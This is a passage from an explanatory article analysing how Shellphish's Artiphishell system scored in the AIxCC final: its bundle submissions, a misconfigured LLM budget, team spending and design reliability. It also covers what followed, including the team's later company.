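Artiphishell's nine correct verdicts out of 13 reflect its strategy of answering every report more than the LLM's judgement. A system that answered "correct" every time would have got eight right, and tossing a coin would have produced nine or more correct verdicts about 13% of the time. Answering every report was still the better choice under the rules, since a wrong verdict earned no points but usually lowered the team's score very little.

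### Linking the findings

Artiphishell submitted seven bundles, each pairing a PoV with a patch. All seven were correct, and together they earned 25.29 points, again ranking fifth of the seven teams. The pairing was easy because the system wrote every patch in response to a PoV.

Zhang and colleagues counted 99 bundles across all teams. Eight were wrong, seven because the patch did not work and one because it joined findings that did not belong together. Shellphish's strict checks on patches thus made its bundles reliable as well, while All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain got five of its 13 wrong.

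Shellphish also missed points by submitting only seven bundles, although it had 11 correct patches, each with a PoV. The other four bundles would have been worth about 3 points each. The published counts don't show why the system didn't submit them.

None of Artiphishell's seven bundles included a SARIF report, although the system could link reports to PoVs. Adding the right report to a bundle of a PoV and a patch earned 3 points, three times as much as judging the report correctly. Team Atlanta added the right report to such bundles seven times, for 21 points.

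The largest loss came from the flaws that Artiphishell proved but did not patch. The only possible bundle for such a flaw was the PoV with a matching report, worth 1 point, and most flaws had no report. Without a patch, a team therefore missed out on up to 6 points for the patch and up to 4 for the bundle. Trail of Bits proved the same number of flaws as Shellphish, submitted 19 correct bundles and earned 40 more points for bundles. Together with the 47-point difference in patches, this more than accounts for the 83 points between second place and fifth.

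## What went wrong and the lessons Shellphish drew

Shellphish published its own account of the final, *Shellphish x AIxCC Post-Mortem*, on 22 August 2025, two weeks after the result. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise it briefly, write that the team reported several problems with its system, including a misconfigured LLM budget. They don't identify the other problems or say how the budget was misconfigured, when the team noticed the error or how many points it lost as a result.

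### The budget error and what Shellphish spent

Artiphishell's low spending on LLMs is the most likely sign of the error. It spent $2,900, or 6% of the $50,000 allowed. That is about $55 for each of the 53 challenges, when the budget allowed more than $900. A spending limit set too low could explain this, but so could a design that rarely needed an LLM. Shellphish probably planned to spend more, since Trail of Bits expected Grammar Guy alone to use a sizeable part of the budget.

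Artiphishell still had some access to LLMs despite the error. LLMs wrote all 11 of its successful patches. An LLM also judged SARIF reports at different times during the round, so the component that handled those reports seems to have had access whenever it needed it.

After the result, Trail of Bits (2025) published a table of what the top five teams had spent. It gives each amount as a share of the budget for LLMs ($50,000) or computing ($85,000).

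| Team | LLMs | Computing | Total | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 (59%) | $73,900 (87%) | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 (42%) | $18,500 (22%) | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 (23%) | $20,300 (24%) | $31,800 | $151 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 (24%) | $63,200 (74%) | $75,400 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 (6%) | $54,900 (65%) | $57,800 | $425 |

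Computing made up 95% of Shellphish's spending. For each dollar spent on computing, Shellphish earned fewer than half as many points as Team Atlanta. The scoring formula gave no credit for saving money, but the high cost per point shows that a lot of Shellphish's computing earned no points.

### How far the error explains the score

Ranking the seven teams by LLM spending gives the same order as the final standings, except that Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain are swapped. This could mean that LLM use won points, in which case a budget error would have greatly lowered a team's score.

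However, a system also stops spending its budget when it stops working. Lacrosse, which failed early, used only 8% of its computing budget. Trail of Bits and Theori, which largely stopped gaining points partway through the round, each used less than a quarter of theirs. With only seven teams, it isn't possible to separate the effect of LLM use on the ranking from the effect of staying in operation.

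Artiphishell appears to have kept running throughout the round. It used almost two thirds of its computing budget, and Zhang and colleagues include Shellphish among the teams whose systems reported activity throughout. But Shellphish spent only about 5 cents on LLMs for every dollar it spent on computing, compared with 19 cents for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and 40 cents for Team Atlanta. This suggests that something limited LLM use in particular, although individual components may also have failed.

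More money for LLMs would not have solved all of Shellphish's problems. 42-b3yond-6ug spent even less on LLMs and still proved 13 more flaws than Shellphish. Plain fuzzing also found C flaws that Artiphishell missed, and a shortage of LLM money probably doesn't explain those misses unless Artiphishell's fuzzers were waiting for LLM output.

The error could have hurt patching more, because every patch needed an LLM. Artiphishell submitted eight fewer correct patches than Trail of Bits, although both teams proved the same number of flaws. If a larger LLM budget had closed that gap, each extra patch and its bundle would have added about 8 points together. Shellphish would then have scored about 200 points, enough for fourth place but about 10 short of third place and a prize.

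That estimate attributes the whole difference in patches to the budget, which is probably too much. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain spent four times as much as Shellphish on LLMs, proved the same number of flaws and produced only three more correct patches. But the estimate leaves out any further flaws that Artiphishell's LLM agents might have found with more money. Shellphish might well have finished fourth without the budget error, but the error is unlikely to account for most of the 257 points between Shellphish and Team Atlanta.

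### Broad coverage and reliability

Zhang and colleagues think Shellphish and Team Atlanta both aimed to cover as many techniques as possible and differed mainly in reliability. In an earlier version of their study, they described Artiphishell more bluntly as over-engineered at the expense of reliability, so that it missed flaws that basic techniques could handle.

Team Atlanta ran several bug-finding modules that worked independently and shared useful inputs, along with eight patching agents. If one module failed, the others could often continue. Artiphishell's components, by contrast, relied on one another's results, so a fault in one could leave others with nothing to work on. It is unclear whether this happened often in the final, because Zhang and colleagues don't trace the missed flaws back through Artiphishell's components.

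Team Atlanta's system had failures too. It did no useful work on the Apache POI challenges, which contained seven of the 23 known Java flaws, although it kept signalling that it was running. In its account of the final, Team Atlanta says it felt more relief than excitement at winning, because it had only hoped that its system would run as intended.

Simpler designs did at least as well as Artiphishell at finding flaws. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain wrote its 23 LLM strategies as separate scripts with few dependencies, and proved as many flaws as Shellphish. 42-b3yond-6ug chose simple, stable technology and proved far more, but its system still failed when it hit its submission bug.

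Many of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found across the seven systems were small. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input, so a system that tested the input once would throw away a correct PoV. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. In shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, one long function contained five separate memory errors. Systems that sorted crashes by function treated them as one and missed the points for the others. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of these faults affected Artiphishell.

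At the award ceremony, AIxCC gave Shellphish an informal "Best Telemetry" prize for its reports of LLM and system activity during the round. But the organisers had designed this reporting mainly for monitoring and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to use for working out why a system had failed.

Their comparison also comes from a rival. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta started and directed the study, Cen Zhang of the same team led the writing, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for it. However, the researchers sent draft sections to all seven teams, and two leading members of Shellphish, Wil Gibbs and Yan Shoshitaishvili, provided feedback. Only three teams confirmed the sections they received. Georgia Tech (2026), where many of the authors work, reports that the study was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

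The scores and the missed flaws come from the organisers' records, so they don't depend on Team Atlanta's judgement. The claim that Artiphishell had too many parts is an interpretation that fits the evidence, but the researchers did not test it by removing components and rerunning the system.

### What members of Shellphish have said

Before Shellphish knew its result, the team mostly described its system's design and its own history. UC Santa Barbara announced on 26 June 2025 that Shellphish was submitting Artiphishell after two years of work. On 8 July, two members known as clasm and honululu discussed the submission in an 84-minute episode of the podcast CTF Radiooo, *Shellphish's final AIxCC Submission with clasm and honululu* (2025). They talked about the team's development, DARPA's earlier challenges, the money at stake and how Artiphishell worked.

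The institutional announcements after the result presented the project as a success and did not mention the system problems. The ACTION AI Institute, which Giovanni Vigna directs and the US National Science Foundation funds, described Artiphishell as a direct application of its research. Vigna said such systems offered "a scalable path to securing the global software supply chain".

The institute made some claims that the evidence did not support. It described Artiphishell's patches as mathematically sound, but the system's checks could not prove a patch correct. It also said the finalists spent an average of about $152 to find and patch a vulnerability, but the five highest-placed teams spent about $3,200 for each correct patch, and Shellphish spent about $5,250.

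OpenAI later recognised UC Santa Barbara's Security Lab for using more than 10 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that LLMs read and write, during two years of work on the competition. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* compares this to about 2,740 fairly long ChatGPT conversations every day for two years. The figure doesn't measure how well Artiphishell worked, but it shows that the developers relied heavily on LLMs while building it, which makes the low spending in the final look more like an accident than a choice.

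Gibbs, who co-led the team of 25, has spoken most directly about what he learned. Interviewed for *PhD student goes from 'hackademic' to funded founder with cybersecurity solutions* (ASU News, March 2026), he warned that many people adopt AI simply because it is exciting. He said an LLM's wrong answer can look right, and a user who doesn't check the results carefully may not notice the error until something breaks. His remarks concern LLMs in general and don't explain any particular failure in the final.

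Gibbs has also described an LLM solving a problem in DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, where teams compete to solve hacking puzzles. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that players at the August 2025 contest solved two challenges with major help from LLMs but found LLMs of little use for the rest. By December, LLMs could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another difficult contest, without human help.

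### Artiphishell since the final

AIxCC's online archive offers the semifinal and final versions of Artiphishell and the other six systems as open source. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered the finalists a further $1.4 million to use their technology in software for critical infrastructure. But reusing a complete system is difficult. Artiphishell depends on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists, and running it cost Shellphish almost $1,100 per challenge in the final. Zhang and colleagues think that individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine.

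Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS project is meant to make the finalists' work easier to reuse. In February 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) podcast *What's in the SOSS?* presented it as a standard infrastructure for combining the best parts of different systems. OpenSSF reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP, and that maintainers have fixed nine of them. 42-b3yond-6ug has extended its own system and found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other software.

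Shellphish's main successor project is a company, also called Artiphishell, with Gibbs as chief executive. All five founders come from Shellphish, including Lukas Dresel, who presented the original system with Gibbs at DEF CON. The company says the research from the competition "now ships as a product" and invites people to apply for early access. By March 2026 it had raised about $1.5 million, and Gibbs hoped to raise a larger amount by the end of the year.

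The company's product has a narrower task than the competition system. It examines warnings from a customer's existing tools rather than searching for new flaws. For each warning, it checks whether an attacker could reach the code and tries to trigger the flaw. If it succeeds, it writes a patch and gives the customer a way to reproduce the failure. Otherwise, the warning moves down the list.

This approach fits Gibbs's warning about plausible mistakes. In the final, Artiphishell accepted an LLM's judgement of each SARIF report without testing it. The company's product treats a warning as confirmed only after a working demonstration.

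In the one test Gibbs has described, the product reproduced about 50 of 1,000 warnings. He says a customer could review those in ten minutes, while the full list would take thousands of hours. He does not say how many of the other 950 were real. Failure to reproduce a warning is only weak evidence that it is harmless, since Artiphishell missed more than half of the known flaws in the final. However, checking a warning that gives a location is easier than searching a whole code base, and the models available to the company have improved since then.

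Zhang and colleagues expect those stronger models to let developers build such systems with fewer components and less human involvement. They still recommend combining LLMs with conventional tools such as fuzzers, because an LLM can invent facts and give different answers to the same question.
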